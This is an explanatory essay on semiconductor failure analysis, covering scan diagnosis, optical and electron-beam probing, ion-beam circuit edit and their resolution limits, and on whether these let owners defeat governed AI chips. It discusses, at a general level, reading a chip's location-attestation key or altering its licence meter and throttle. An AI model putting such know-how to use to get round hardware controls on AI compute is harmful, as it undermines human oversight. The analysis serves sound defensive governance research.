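# Why failure-analysis capability keeps pace with the leading semiconductor process node, and what that means for protecting governed AI chips

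## Failure analysis, chip generations and the claim in question

Failure analysis is finding out where and why a manufactured chip fails. Chipmakers run dedicated laboratories for it, with electrical testers, lasers, electron microscopes and ion beams, and use the results to correct a design or a manufacturing process. If an engineer can use these instruments to read the voltage on a wire deep inside a chip, or to cut that wire and lay another, an attacker may be able to do the same to break into a circuit that the designer meant to keep locked.

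Some AI governance researchers now propose using locked circuits of this sort to make AI processors report on their own use or stop working without a licence. The most advanced processors have the smallest parts, but the chipmaker still has to find faults among them, so their size may not keep them out of an attacker's reach.

### The layers of a logic die

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a circuit, and a logic die is one whose circuit mainly computes rather than stores data. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Moore describes today's advanced silicon as a single layer of transistors, the switches that do the computing, under more than a dozen layers of metal wiring. Engineers number the wiring layers from the transistors upward. The lowest layers are the finest and connect neighbouring transistors, while the coarser upper layers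 carry signals and power over longer distances.

The frontside of a die is the face with the signal wiring. The opposite face, the backside, has traditionally been bare silicon. A package encloses the die and connects it to the circuit board. In high-performance chips, the die usually sits face down in its package, with the backside towards the cooler. Anyone trying to reach a transistor can go through a dozen layers of metal on the frontside or through the silicon on the backside. Analysts have long preferred the backside because infrared light passes through silicon, but the newest designs put power wiring there too.

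A large AI processor contains several dies, some made on the leading-edge process and others on an older one. AMD launched its Instinct MI455X accelerator on 23 July 2026. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* reports that it has 320 billion transistors in all, with eight computing dies made on the 2 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and two dies for cache and data traffic made on an older 3 nm process. A designer could put a security circuit on either kind of die.

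### What a node name measures

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, with a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and two of them would span about ten silicon atoms. The wires and switches on a 2 nm chip are wider than that.

Node names once referred to a physical dimension. Moore recounts that through the 1970s and 1980s, the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it) happened to be about the same as half the distance from one metal wire to the next, and that number became the name of the node. The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s, and transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. At the 22 nm node in 2011, Intel changed the shape of its transistors so that the current ran through thin upright fins. The gates were 26 nm long, half the wire spacing was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, so none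 of these dimensions matched the node's name.

A better measure of density is pitch, the distance from one feature to the next identical one. For the 5 nm node, Moore cites a gate pitch of 48 nm and a wire pitch of 36 nm, taken from an industry roadmap kept by the engineering society IEEE. The 2021 edition of that roadmap projected 45 nm and 20 nm for the generation it labels "2.1 nm". Multiplying the two pitches gives a rough minimum area for a transistor, which falls by about half, from 1,728 to 900 square nanometres. If the node names were lengths, the area would have fallen to about a sixth. These figures are projections from two editions of the roadmap, and actual products differ from them, but not by enough to close the gap between a half and a sixth.

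Pitch is more useful than the node name to both analysts and attackers because it determines how finely a beam must focus, or how precisely a needle must land, to single out one wire from its neighbour. Singling out a wire gets harder between 5 nm and 2 nm, but by much less than the names suggest.

### One failing chip, from tester to microscope

When a new processor fails its electrical test, engineers have little more than a list of wrong outputs. To narrow down the cause, they use scan chains, which designers build into the chip for this purpose. In test mode, the chip's storage elements link into long chains, so a tester can load a pattern, run the circuit and read out the result. Diagnosis software then traces each wrong output back through the design to a list of possible faults. *Efficient Fault Localization and Failure Analysis Techniques for Improving IC Yield* (Oberai and Yuan,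 2018) lists the kinds of fault the software has to consider, including a line stuck at 0 or 1, a short between two wires, a broken wire, a transistor that always or never conducts, and a signal that arrives late.

If hundreds of dies have failed, engineers also have to choose which one to examine. Practitioners interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Automation and AI Improve Failure Analysis* consider this choice critical. Diagnosis across many dies shows which causes are common and which die is most likely to be worth examining.

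At this point a suspect is only a name in a design file, and the engineer still has to find it on the silicon. Navigation software aligns the design layout with the microscope image so that the engineer can move to a particular wire by name. This works only if the engineer has the design files.

The next step is fault localization, which means narrowing the failure to a small area or a single circuit node (a point in the circuit, unrelated to process nodes). *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a 2024 white paper by Kirby and Gu from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, describes the usual order for advanced chips, which starts with optical methods. In optical probing, the engineer shines a laser through the backside of the chip and reads voltages inside it from the light its transistors reflect. Other methods detect the heat or faint light that a defect gives off. On current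 chips, optical methods narrow the search to an area that still holds many transistors, so electron-beam probing follows. In a vacuum, a focused electron beam reads voltages at fine enough resolution to narrow the search to a few transistors. The chip is powered up and running during both kinds of probing.

The engineers then start to destroy the chip. They strip the wiring layer by layer with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that images, mills and deposits material with a fine beam of ions. Kirby and Gu show a 5 nm device on which analysts went from the tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts, using changes in an electrical current to tell which layer they had reached. Next, the engineers use nanoprobing, touching individual contacts with very fine needles to measure a single transistor. Last, they cut out a slice about 20 nm thick and image it at atomic scale with a transmission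 electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. If the earlier steps pointed to the wrong spot, the slice will miss the defect, and the cutting may well have destroyed the evidence.

Circuit edit branches off from this sequence before the destructive final steps. When the fault lies in the design and engineers think they know the correction, they can order new masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer, and manufacture the chip again. Or they can try the correction on a die they already have, by milling down to the site with a FIB and cutting a connection or depositing a new one. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's product page *Circuit Edit Systems*, circuit edit is used after tests of the first silicon and during the early months of production, when output is still improving. It is also used to resolve reliability problems and to make a handful of working chips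 for outside developers. Oberai and Yuan describe software that simulates the new connections beforehand and displays what lies beneath a planned cut, since milling slightly too far will damage whatever is there.

An attacker is mainly interested in probing, which reads a chip, and circuit edit, which changes it, because both leave the chip running. Destructive steps are less directly useful, but an attacker with several copies of a chip can destroy some to learn how the rest are laid out.

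### What a governed AI chip has to protect

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator with built-in functions that report on, license or limit its use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is an early and detailed proposal. It centres on a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the firmware is valid and, where the rules require an operating licence, that licence is up to date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of functions.

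One governance mechanism checks a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server estimates the distance between them from the delay. The check depends on the key staying secret. An owner who managed to read it could load it onto a second device, leave that device in a permitted country to answer the challenges, and take the real chip somewhere else.

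The other is licensing, in which a meter counts the chip's work and a throttle slows or stops the chip once it has used up its licence. The chip checks the licence's signature against the licence provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody should be able to rewrite. None of this has to be secret, but the owner gains by altering it so that the meter undercounts, the throttle never engages, or the chip accepts another party's signature.

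So a governed chip needs protection against an owner who might use probing to read its secret key, or circuit edit to change its logic or stored data.

Most work on chip security has tried to protect users from somebody else, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but here the attacker may be the user who owns the chip. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including a company that simply wants to evade a regulation. Unlike a thief, such an adversary already has the chip on site, can take its time, and can practise on thousands of other copies in a data centre. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

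O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three settings to describe how far an owner would go to attack a chip. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. An invasive attack, which means opening the package and working on the die, is expensive and leaves marks, so it fits mainly the open setting, or the covert one if nobody ever inspects the chip.

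### The claim and the hope

O'Gara and colleagues describe two opposing effects but do not weigh them against each other. They note that the failure-analysis methods required for chip manufacturing also make it easier for attackers to inspect and modify a chip. They also note that shrinking features, additional wiring layers and increasingly complex packages can make it harder for an attacker to find and reach a particular security circuit.

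The first observation can be turned into an argument:

1. A chipmaker cannot bring a new node into profitable production without finding the faults in chips of that node.
2. Finding those faults takes tools that can reach individual circuits at that node.
3. So such tools exist for every node in production.
4. What the tools do for the chipmaker's engineers, they can also do for an attacker who holds the same chip.

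If all of this is right, so is the claim that small geometry alone will not protect a governed chip. The opposing hope is that at some node the features become too small to attack.

Two weaknesses in the argument are already apparent. The fourth step ignores the engineer's design files, scan chains and ready supply of spare dies, and an attacker may have only the spare dies. The second step is more convincing for some tools than for others. A chipmaker has to find its faults, but if it cannot edit a finished die, it can still pay for new masks. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect tools that can read the newest chips than tools that can rewire them.

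The hope has some support from within the trade. Semiconductor Engineering's *Failure to Launch* reports that rising transistor density and new chip architectures are making traditional fault isolation (another term for fault localization) harder. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes test equipment, responds in the article that designers must plan long before production for how engineers will find defects. The new obstacles limit older tools, but they do not clearly help protect locked chips, because a designer who follows Basoco's advice adds more ways to access the chip's internals.

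### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

Whether failure analysis keeps pace with the leading node depends on what "keeps pace" means. It could mean that at least one laboratory can analyze failures in the newest chips at all, that laboratories can do so with useful success rates and speed, or that they can do so soon after the node enters production. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

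*SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026), a conference talk scheduled for 6 October 2026, presents three cases in which analysts traced defects in 2 nm circuits, one in the circuitry around a memory array, one in a chain of a hundred inverters and one in a frequency divider. According to the abstract, such work needs finer resolution than optical techniques can provide, and the analysts combined an optical method with nanoprobing and an electron microscope. These cases show that some analysts can localize faults at 2 nm, but not how many attempts failed, and none of them involves reading data from a running processor or rewiring one.

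Figures on the speed and success rate of failure analysis tend to come from companies that sell the instruments. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* states that nanoprobing raises the success rate of physical failure analysis at the most advanced logic nodes from less than 5% to more than 90%. The 90% figure warrants caution because it comes from a vendor. If the 5% figure is roughly right, a laboratory without nanoprobing could still find some defects, but would fail about 19 times in 20. Kirby and Gu, at the same company, maintain that time to data and success rate "continue to be met", but give no figures for either. Semiconductor Engineering, however, concludes that the exact causes of failure in some of the newest chips are still hard to determine.

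The success rate needed also depends on the goal. A chipmaker with hundreds of failing dies can ruin most of them as long as the rest reveal the cause. An attacker who needs one secret from one particular chip gets a single try, while an attacker who wants to unlock a warehouse of chips must succeed repeatedly at a tolerable price.

TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). The talk on 2 nm defects came about a year later. Its abstract names no manufacturer, and analysts publish some time after they do the work, so a year is only a rough upper limit on the delay for that one kind of analysis. The delay matters because AI chips have short working lives, which O'Gara and colleagues assume to be around three years. A tool that became available four years after its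 node would be too late to use against the first governed chips made on that node, but one that became available within a year would leave them exposed for most of their working lives.

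## The economic argument: why chipmakers pay for tools that work on their newest chips

The case for expecting analysis tools at every new node is mainly about money:

1. A new manufacturing process starts out producing many dies that do not work.
2. The share of working dies rises only as engineers find out why the others fail.
3. A new chip design has mistakes of its own, and engineers have to find them on first silicon, the first chips that come back from the factory.
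4. Scrapped dies and late products cost far more than analysis tools do.
5. So foundries (contract chip manufacturers), chip designers and toolmakers pay for tools that work on a new node before volume production begins.

### Yield and how it improves

A factory makes many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Yield is the share of those dies that work. It depends on the defect density, which is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and on the size of the die, since a larger die is more likely to catch a defect. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random, a die of area A on a process with defect density D has a yield of

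Y = e^(−A × D)

A 70% yield therefore implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre if the die measures 1 cm², and 0.06 if it measures 6 cm². Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, was making this point when he complained about people who quote yield percentages without a die size (TrendForce, *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*, 2024).

Intel's 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2 nm, had a difficult start. *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Intel said in late 2025 that yields were improving by about 7% a month. By July 2026, analysts at BlueFin Research Partners thought the process had probably reached the lower end of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the usual range for a mature process. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) puts the yield at 70% by November,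 but Gelsinger's complaint applies to that figure unless the die size is also given.

TSMC seems to do more of this work before production starts. AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* reports that its 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre in 2020, while volume production was still building up. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a TSMC slide from April 2025, two quarters before mass production of 2 nm chips, showing that the new process had fewer defects than its three predecessors had at the same stage. Intel is also tracking defects early on 14A, the process after 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reports that Intel's chief financial officer praised the fall in defect density in 2026, although TechSpot puts volume production for outside customers in 2029. Much of the low-yield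 period therefore comes before customers can buy the chips, and an analysis tool that becomes available only at volume production is too late to help during that time.

The second premise should say "mostly" instead of "only", because engineers can also raise yield by tuning a process from measurements on the wafer, without dissecting a failed chip. Samuel Lesko of the instrument maker Bruker told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers adjust the polishing of wafers until the surface is flat enough. But a flat wafer can still have broken wires, and the magazine's *Failure to Launch* calls failure analysis an essential step towards sufficient yield.

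### What three points of yield are worth

TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) takes its wafer price from the Taiwanese press. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a customer buys wafers at that price to make a large die of 6 cm². About 90 fit on a wafer. The formula above then gives these results:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of a 6 cm² die | Wafer cost per good 6 cm² die |
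|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 9% | about $3,700 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 30% | about $1,100 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | about $600 |

At the bottom of the table, raising yield another three points, from 55% to 58%, would cut the cost of a good die from about $606 to $575, saving $31 million on a million good dies. When 28 nm was an advanced node, the trade magazine Electronic Design reported that a focused ion beam instrument cost over $1 million. Today's instruments probably cost more, but the savings would still pay for many of them.

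These figures overstate the gain because designers of large chips usually include spare units, so they can still sell some dies with a defect, and because failure analysis accounts for only part of any improvement. Larger claims rest on weaker evidence. TechNode's *TSMC boosts 2nm test chip yield by 6%* (2024) relays a since-deleted post, apparently by a TSMC employee, that a 6% improvement had saved customers billions of dollars. TechNode later reported an expected capacity of 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that volume, customers would spend about $10.8 billion a year on 2 nm wafers, and 6% more good dies would be worth roughly $650 million a year. Saving billions would therefore take several years or much more capacity.

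### Mistakes in the design

Even a well-made chip can fail because its design is wrong. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of the chip projects it surveyed achieved first-silicon success, which means going into production without a second version. The share was 14.4% in the 2024 survey. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before that and a historical level of about 30%, but between 2022 and 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits respondents, which may explain part of the long decline. On any of these figures, most new chips need correcting.

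Simulation catches most mistakes before manufacture. *Product Circuit Validation and Failure Debug* (Susanto, Goh and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that engineers find about 2% of logic bugs and 10% of circuit bugs only when they test prototypes. Circuit bugs appear under certain operating conditions, such as a particular voltage or temperature. A few such bugs can delay a product for a long time. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* counts six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor before it shipped. By mid-2022, its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through twelve versions, and Intel had not fully validated any of them for volume shipment. Nvidia, which also simulates its chips extensively, often needs less than a year for the whole process, so the amount of debugging a chip needs on silicon depends a good deal on who designed it.

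### A circuit edit against new masks

Circuit edit proved its value to Intel in April 1989, when the company demonstrated its new i486 processor running several operating systems at a trade show. Livengood, Tan and colleagues report in *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* that engineers had used a focused ion beam to cut one wire and lay another on every chip shown, and that none would have worked without the edit. Intel would otherwise have had to correct the masks and wait for new chips.

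That alternative has become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that a complete mask set costs over $1 million for 28 nm, over $10 million for 7 nm and around $40 million for 3 nm. A leading-edge process uses more than 60 masks, so each 3 nm mask costs roughly $660,000 on average. A correction normally requires replacing only some of them, but replacing five (an illustrative number) would cost about $3.3 million, excluding wafers.

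Wafer processing takes six to eight weeks, according to David Akerson of Thermo Fisher Scientific, whom Wong (2022) interviewed for *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs*. In *Intro to Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Chip Circuit Edit*, Kang puts the time from an idea to working parts at up to three months with new masks and one to two weeks with a circuit edit.

The price of an edit is less certain. Electronic Design gives "hundreds or thousands of dollars", compared with $5 million to $10 million for new wafers. *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), from EAG Laboratories, which sells circuit edits, gives the same figures for work at 7 nm. *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable*, an article on EAG's website about 28 nm chips, uses almost identical wording. All three seem to repeat one old estimate, so a deliberately high assumption of $20,000 per edit is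 safer.

An edit may save the chipmaker a second round of new masks if the first correction turns out to be wrong or incomplete, though volume production needs the first round anyway. With $3.3 million at stake, a $20,000 trial is worth the money as long as the correction has more than a 0.6% chance of being wrong. If nine edits in ten fail, the threshold rises to 6%, which is still a low chance of error for an engineer's first guess about a subtle bug. Each round avoided also saves two or three months, and SemiAnalysis thinks that for a company of Intel's size the delay hurts more than the cost of the masks.

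So a chipmaker can afford to keep trying edits that usually fail, and its willingness to pay for them is poor evidence that they usually work. EAG concedes that many experts consider circuit edit unfeasible below 20 nm, but it reports successful edits at 7 nm for customers in research and development, if the engineer can find a spot on the die with enough room. Edits also don't eliminate the need for new versions of a chip. *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, by Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, describes circuit edit as a critical step in Intel's debugging since 1989, yet Intel's Sapphire Rapids still went through twelve versions.

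### Who develops the tools

Large chipmakers do some of the tool development themselves. Intel's job advertisement for a *Post Silicon Debug Pathfinding Engineer* describes a team responsible for the next generation of ion beams, circuit edit and transistor probing. Such teams also work with instruments made by other companies. Tan and colleagues, all at Intel, tested a neon beam on a machine from the German optics company Zeiss by cutting through the backside of a 22 nm chip and stopping at the transistors.

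Chipmakers also tell toolmakers what they will need. In 2011, Livengood and colleagues at Intel published requirements for editing 22 nm chips, due in production the following year, and 11 nm chips, which they expected about five years later. EDFAS, the professional society for failure analysts, sets out needs for the whole industry in a technology roadmap. Zhang, an Nvidia engineer, is the lead author of *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, which covers nanoprobing and circuit edit among other methods. So at least one company that designs leading AI chips helps specify the tools that could open them.

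Toolmakers build for customers they expect to have. In June 2022, Akerson was already promoting a circuit-edit instrument, the Centrios HX, for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel. TSMC first used such transistors more than three years later, at 2 nm. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells the HX for chips below 7 nm and a separate model for 14 nm and above.

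None of these documents gives a budget, but the spending is small compared with the cost of a node. TechInsights' *Cost Explorer* (2025) puts research and development for a leading-edge process at close to $10 billion. TechNode's report on wafer prices gives $725 million for taking 2 nm from research to mass production, so the two figures must cover very different things. An instrument that costs a few million dollars is under 1% of even the lower figure.

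The record shows that toolmakers and chipmakers prepare years ahead. The economic argument also depends on the tools working by the time they are needed, which the record doesn't show. Listing the requirements for an instrument doesn't mean it exists, and an instrument on sale may still fail on most of the jobs customers bring to it.

### How scan diagnosis works

A larger gap in the argument is that a chipmaker needs to know why its chips fail but doesn't need any particular instrument to find out. If a chip's own test circuits can show why it failed, nobody has to probe its wires with a beam or a needle.

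Scan diagnosis goes a long way in this direction. Suppose a tester runs a pattern through the scan chains and two of the values that come out are wrong. The software lists every gate that could have influenced each one, perhaps 300 gates for one and 500 for the other. If a single defect caused both errors, it must lie where the two groups overlap, in, say, 20 gates. The software then simulates a fault at each of these 20 and compares the results with the tester's record. It discards any fault that would have upset patterns the chip passed. Perhaps four candidates remain. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

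Sometimes no test pattern can separate the last few candidates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so its output is always 0 whether one input or the output itself is stuck at 0. A tester cannot tell these faults apart, even though they may be on different wires.

Knowing the layout rules out some candidates, because two wires can short together only where they run close to each other. Other software looks for defects inside a gate, or for a break in the scan chain itself, which garbles the data passing through it. Siemens' *Chain diagnosis improvements for the age of backside power* presents methods of this kind as a way to help laboratories that now find it very hard to isolate faults physically. In another presentation, *Scan diagnosis*, Siemens says its software can cut the time for failure analysis and yield analysis by up to 90%. Siemens sells the software, and 90%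 is a maximum, but some saving is plausible because a laboratory that starts with four candidates has much less to search than one that starts with a whole die.

### How far built-in test can replace physical tools

Diagnosis software identifies the location and type of a fault, but not whether a wire broke because of a dust particle, a bad etch or a gap in the metal. Engineers cannot fix the problem until they know the cause. Trevan Landin of Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells transmission electron microscopes, told Semiconductor Engineering that only these microscopes provide this "ground truth". Siemens does not sell microscopes, but it also presents its software as a way to give physical analysts a smaller area to examine.

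Chips that fail only sometimes are also hard to diagnose with software. A signal that arrives slightly late may pass every scan test and then cause an error at full speed in a warm server. Susanto and colleagues, at the foundry GlobalFoundries, describe built-in test as well established and efficient. But they also report that engineers had increasingly added laser-scanning microscopes over the preceding decade to trace internal logic and slow signal paths, so chipmakers kept buying optical tools even when they had good test circuits.

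Foundries can also learn a great deal about a new process from dedicated test structures, without opening a customer's processor. These are simple circuits that they put on a wafer to find out how well the process works, such as a long folded wire that reveals breaks or a long series of the vertical connections between wiring layers. Memory arrays serve the same purpose, because the address of a bad bit shows engineers where to look. The inverter chain and frequency divider in the 2 nm cases from October 2026 may well have been test structures too.

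Chipmakers can also work around design mistakes without physical access. Designers often include settings that switch off a troublesome feature, and firmware can sometimes avoid a bug. Lesly Endrinal, who leads silicon failure analysis engineering at Google, believes that the tools are falling behind the chips. Endrinal, like Basoco at Teradyne, wants designers to plan for debugging from the start.

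Built-in test reduces the need for tools that probe a running chip, which are the tools an attacker would most like to have. It does much less to replace the last step of failure analysis, cutting the chip open and examining it under a microscope. A chipmaker could therefore keep its yields up with excellent diagnosis software and microscopes while its ability to read or rewire a live circuit fell behind.

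### What demand can guarantee

Commercial demand guarantees that chipmakers have some way to trace a chip's failure to its cause, at least for faults common enough to hurt yield or serious enough to delay a product. No foundry could bring a process to maturity otherwise. Demand does not guarantee that they can examine every wire on the die or diagnose every failed chip, and rare faults may not be worth the expense of finding.

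It also does not make the route available to outsiders. Susanto and colleagues point out that debugging through built-in test requires detailed knowledge of the test circuits, so the work falls to the company that designed the chip rather than the foundry that made it. If even the foundry can lack that knowledge, a customer who has bought the finished chip certainly can.

Physical tools are easier to obtain. Electronic Design notes that few small and medium-sized companies can afford a focused ion beam instrument or the staff to run it, and that most go directly to an external laboratory. Instruments are for sale and skilled operators are for hire, although the operators typically work from the designer's layout files. Demand for physical access therefore tends to make the means of attack available outside the chipmaker. Demand for built-in diagnosis also creates access, but the designer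 can try to lock it before the chip is sold.

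## How light, ion and electron beams compare with transistor dimensions

Demand gives toolmakers a reason to build better instruments, but physics limits how much some instruments can improve. Analysts read a working chip with light or electrons, and cut and rewire it with ions. Shrinking the transistors affects the usefulness of these three beams very differently.

### Infrared light through silicon

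Two points that lie too close together blur into one under a microscope. The smallest separation at which they still appear as two is roughly

d = 0.61 λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens. The numerical aperture equals n sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material the light travels through (the factor by which it slows light) and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. A shorter wavelength or a wider cone gives a sharper image. In air n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1.

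An analyst looking through the backside of a chip generally has to use infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nm. Silicon absorbs visible light because each photon has enough energy to free one of the silicon's electrons, but photons at these infrared wavelengths have too little energy and pass through. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) puts the resolution of an ordinary lens with an NA of 0.8 at about 750 nm when used at around 1,000 nm. The chip in that study was made on a 45 nm process and had 65 nm wires separated by 65 nm gaps in its lowest metal layer, so nearly six wires with their gaps would fit across 750 nm.

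A solid immersion lens improves on this by using silicon's high refractive index of about 3.5. Light has a wavelength about 3.5 times shorter inside the chip than in air, but a microscope can't take full advantage of this through a flat backside. Rays that meet the surface at more than about 17 degrees from the perpendicular reflect back into the chip. The analyst therefore presses the lens, a small dome of silicon, against the backside. These rays then meet its curved surface almost head-on and escape, so the NA can rise towards 3.5. With a common laser wavelength of 1,064 nm and an NA of 3.3, the formula gives about 200 nm.

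Measured results agree with the formula. *High resolution semiconductor inspection by using solid immersion lenses* (2009) describes a microscope with an NA of 2.45 and a wavelength of 1,200 nm. The formula gives a resolution of 299 nm, and the measured resolution was slightly better than 300 nm.

Better lenses can improve resolution only slightly. Laser Focus World's *Silicon hemisphere nails resolution* (2001) already reported a resolution of 230 nm from a lens of this type at Boston University. Raising the NA to 3.5, about the most that silicon allows, would lower the 200 nm figure only to 185 nm. Researchers have achieved finer resolution in special cases. APS Physics' *Zooming in on Failures* describes a team at the National University of Singapore that resolved 100 nm features inside silicon with near-infrared light. However, the team was imaging the chip's structure, and probing a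 running circuit also requires measuring a tiny change in the reflected light.

### Visible light and photon emission

The remaining way to sharpen an optical image is to shorten the wavelength. Eiles and Pardy at Intel used 577 nm yellow light with a lens of gallium phosphide, which is transparent at that wavelength and has a high refractive index (*Visible Laser Probing (VLP) with GaP Solid Immersion Lens*, 2016). They probed circuits at a resolution of 110 nm, close to the 107 nm that the formula gives for an NA of 3.3.

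Visible-light probing is difficult because the light has to get through the chip's silicon. In a 2023 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Google's Endrinal and Qualcomm's Szu Huat Goh explain that probing at 500 to 700 nm requires thinning the silicon to below 5 µm, which they call "highly challenging and risky". An unthinned wafer is about 775 µm thick, so the analyst has to remove more than 99% of the silicon while keeping the chip working.

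Intel's analysts did not expect to keep improving optical methods indefinitely. In *Optical Fault Isolation and Nanoprobing Techniques for the 10 nm Technology Node*, Rahman, Ganguly and colleagues (2015) reported promising results on test chips but wanted better tools for 7 nm and beyond. According to the abstract in ASM International's *ISTFA 2016* (2016), the proceedings of a failure-analysis conference, Eiles and Pardy projected from geometry alone that visible light would meet the industry's needs at 10 nm and 7 nm. They thought their method would very likely be among the last optical ones to succeed.

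Photon emission, the method that collects the chip's own faint light, has worse resolution than either kind of laser probing because the analyst cannot choose the wavelength. According to Endrinal and Goh's column in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, the light's wavelengths are 1,200 nm and above, which limits the resolution to about 240 nm. The resolution gets worse with newer chips because lower supply voltages produce photons with less energy and therefore longer wavelengths.

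### How many gates fit in one optical spot

The table below compares a 200 nm infrared spot and a 110 nm visible one with the pitches of six chip generations. The 28 nm and 7 nm rows use approximate values for TSMC's processes, the 14 nm row uses Intel's, and the 5 nm row uses Moore's figures. The last two rows use the 2021 edition of the IEEE roadmap. Pitches within each class differ by several nanometres between manufacturers, which would change the table's counts only slightly.

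| Class | Gate pitch | Finest wire pitch | Gates across 200 nm | Wires across 200 nm | Gates across 110 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 117 nm | 90 nm | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 14 nm | 70 nm | 52 nm | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 nm | 48 nm | 36 nm | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 nm | 48 nm | 24 nm | 4.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 nm | 45 nm | 20 nm | 4.4 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

Even at 28 nm, infrared light could not quite isolate a single gate. From 28 nm to 2 nm, the node name shrank by a factor of 14, but the number of gates across the infrared spot grew by a factor of only 2.6. That number hardly changes between 5 nm and 2 nm, because most of the density gain comes from packing the wires closer together.

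A spot is round, so it also covers several rows of transistors. A circle 200 nm across has an area of about 31,400 square nanometres, which is 18 times the product of the two pitches at 5 nm and 35 times at 2 nm. A transistor in a compact logic cell is about three wire pitches tall, so the spot covers roughly 6 transistors at 5 nm and 12 at 2 nm.

Analysts can still probe a circuit when a dozen transistors sit under the laser. The formula describes the limit on how well a microscope can separate two sources, but a single source of any size can be detected if its signal is strong enough and nothing nearby drowns it out. An analyst can run a test pattern in which only one of the dozen transistors switches, or filter the reflected light for the frequency at which a chosen circuit switches. When neighbouring transistors switch as well, their signals mix, which analysts call crosstalk. Endrinal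 and Goh expect more crosstalk as chipmakers move from fins to nanosheets, the stacked channels of gate-all-around transistors.

Below the 20 nm process node, one laser spot covers several transistors and their signals mix, but software can separate some of them. In *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods*, Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues (2022) calculated where to place the laser to within 10 nm, recovered the signal of one circuit node from a group, and used the method to find a real fault.

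Another approach is to shrink the region that the laser affects. In laser-assisted device alteration, the analyst uses a laser to disturb transistors slightly and watches whether the chip starts or stops failing. *Two-photon laser-assisted device alteration in silicon integrated-circuits* reports that the ordinary version had begun to leave analysts with dozens of suspect transistors. In the two-photon version, silicon absorbs two infrared photons at once, which happens almost only at the bright centre of the focus. Both approaches get round the optical limit for a particular measurement, but neither produces a sharp image of every transistor in the spot.

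### Ion beams and the smallest reliable edit

Wavelength does not limit how narrowly ions can be focused in practice. *Unmasking the resolution—throughput tradespace of focused-ion-beam machining* (Madison, Villarrubia and colleagues, 2020) gives the wavelength of gallium ions in an ordinary instrument as around a femtometre, a millionth of a nanometre. The beam is still several nanometres wide or more, because electrostatic lenses focus imperfectly and the ions repel one another. Lowering the current reduces the repulsion and narrows the beam, but milling then takes longer and the instrument has more time to drift off target.

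A beam can make a hole wider than the beam itself. Scott, Lundquist and Malik estimated in *Novel Pulsed Spot Milling Technique to Extend Gallium Ion Beam Technology* that circuit edit beyond the 32 nm node would need a spot smaller than 5 nm, for wires less than 100 nm apart. EAG Laboratories claims holes as small as 100 nm by 100 nm, and up to 20 times as deep as they are wide. That figure may date from the 28 nm generation, which the same document discusses at length. If it still holds, the hole would span about three wires at the 5 nm node and about five at the 2 nm node.

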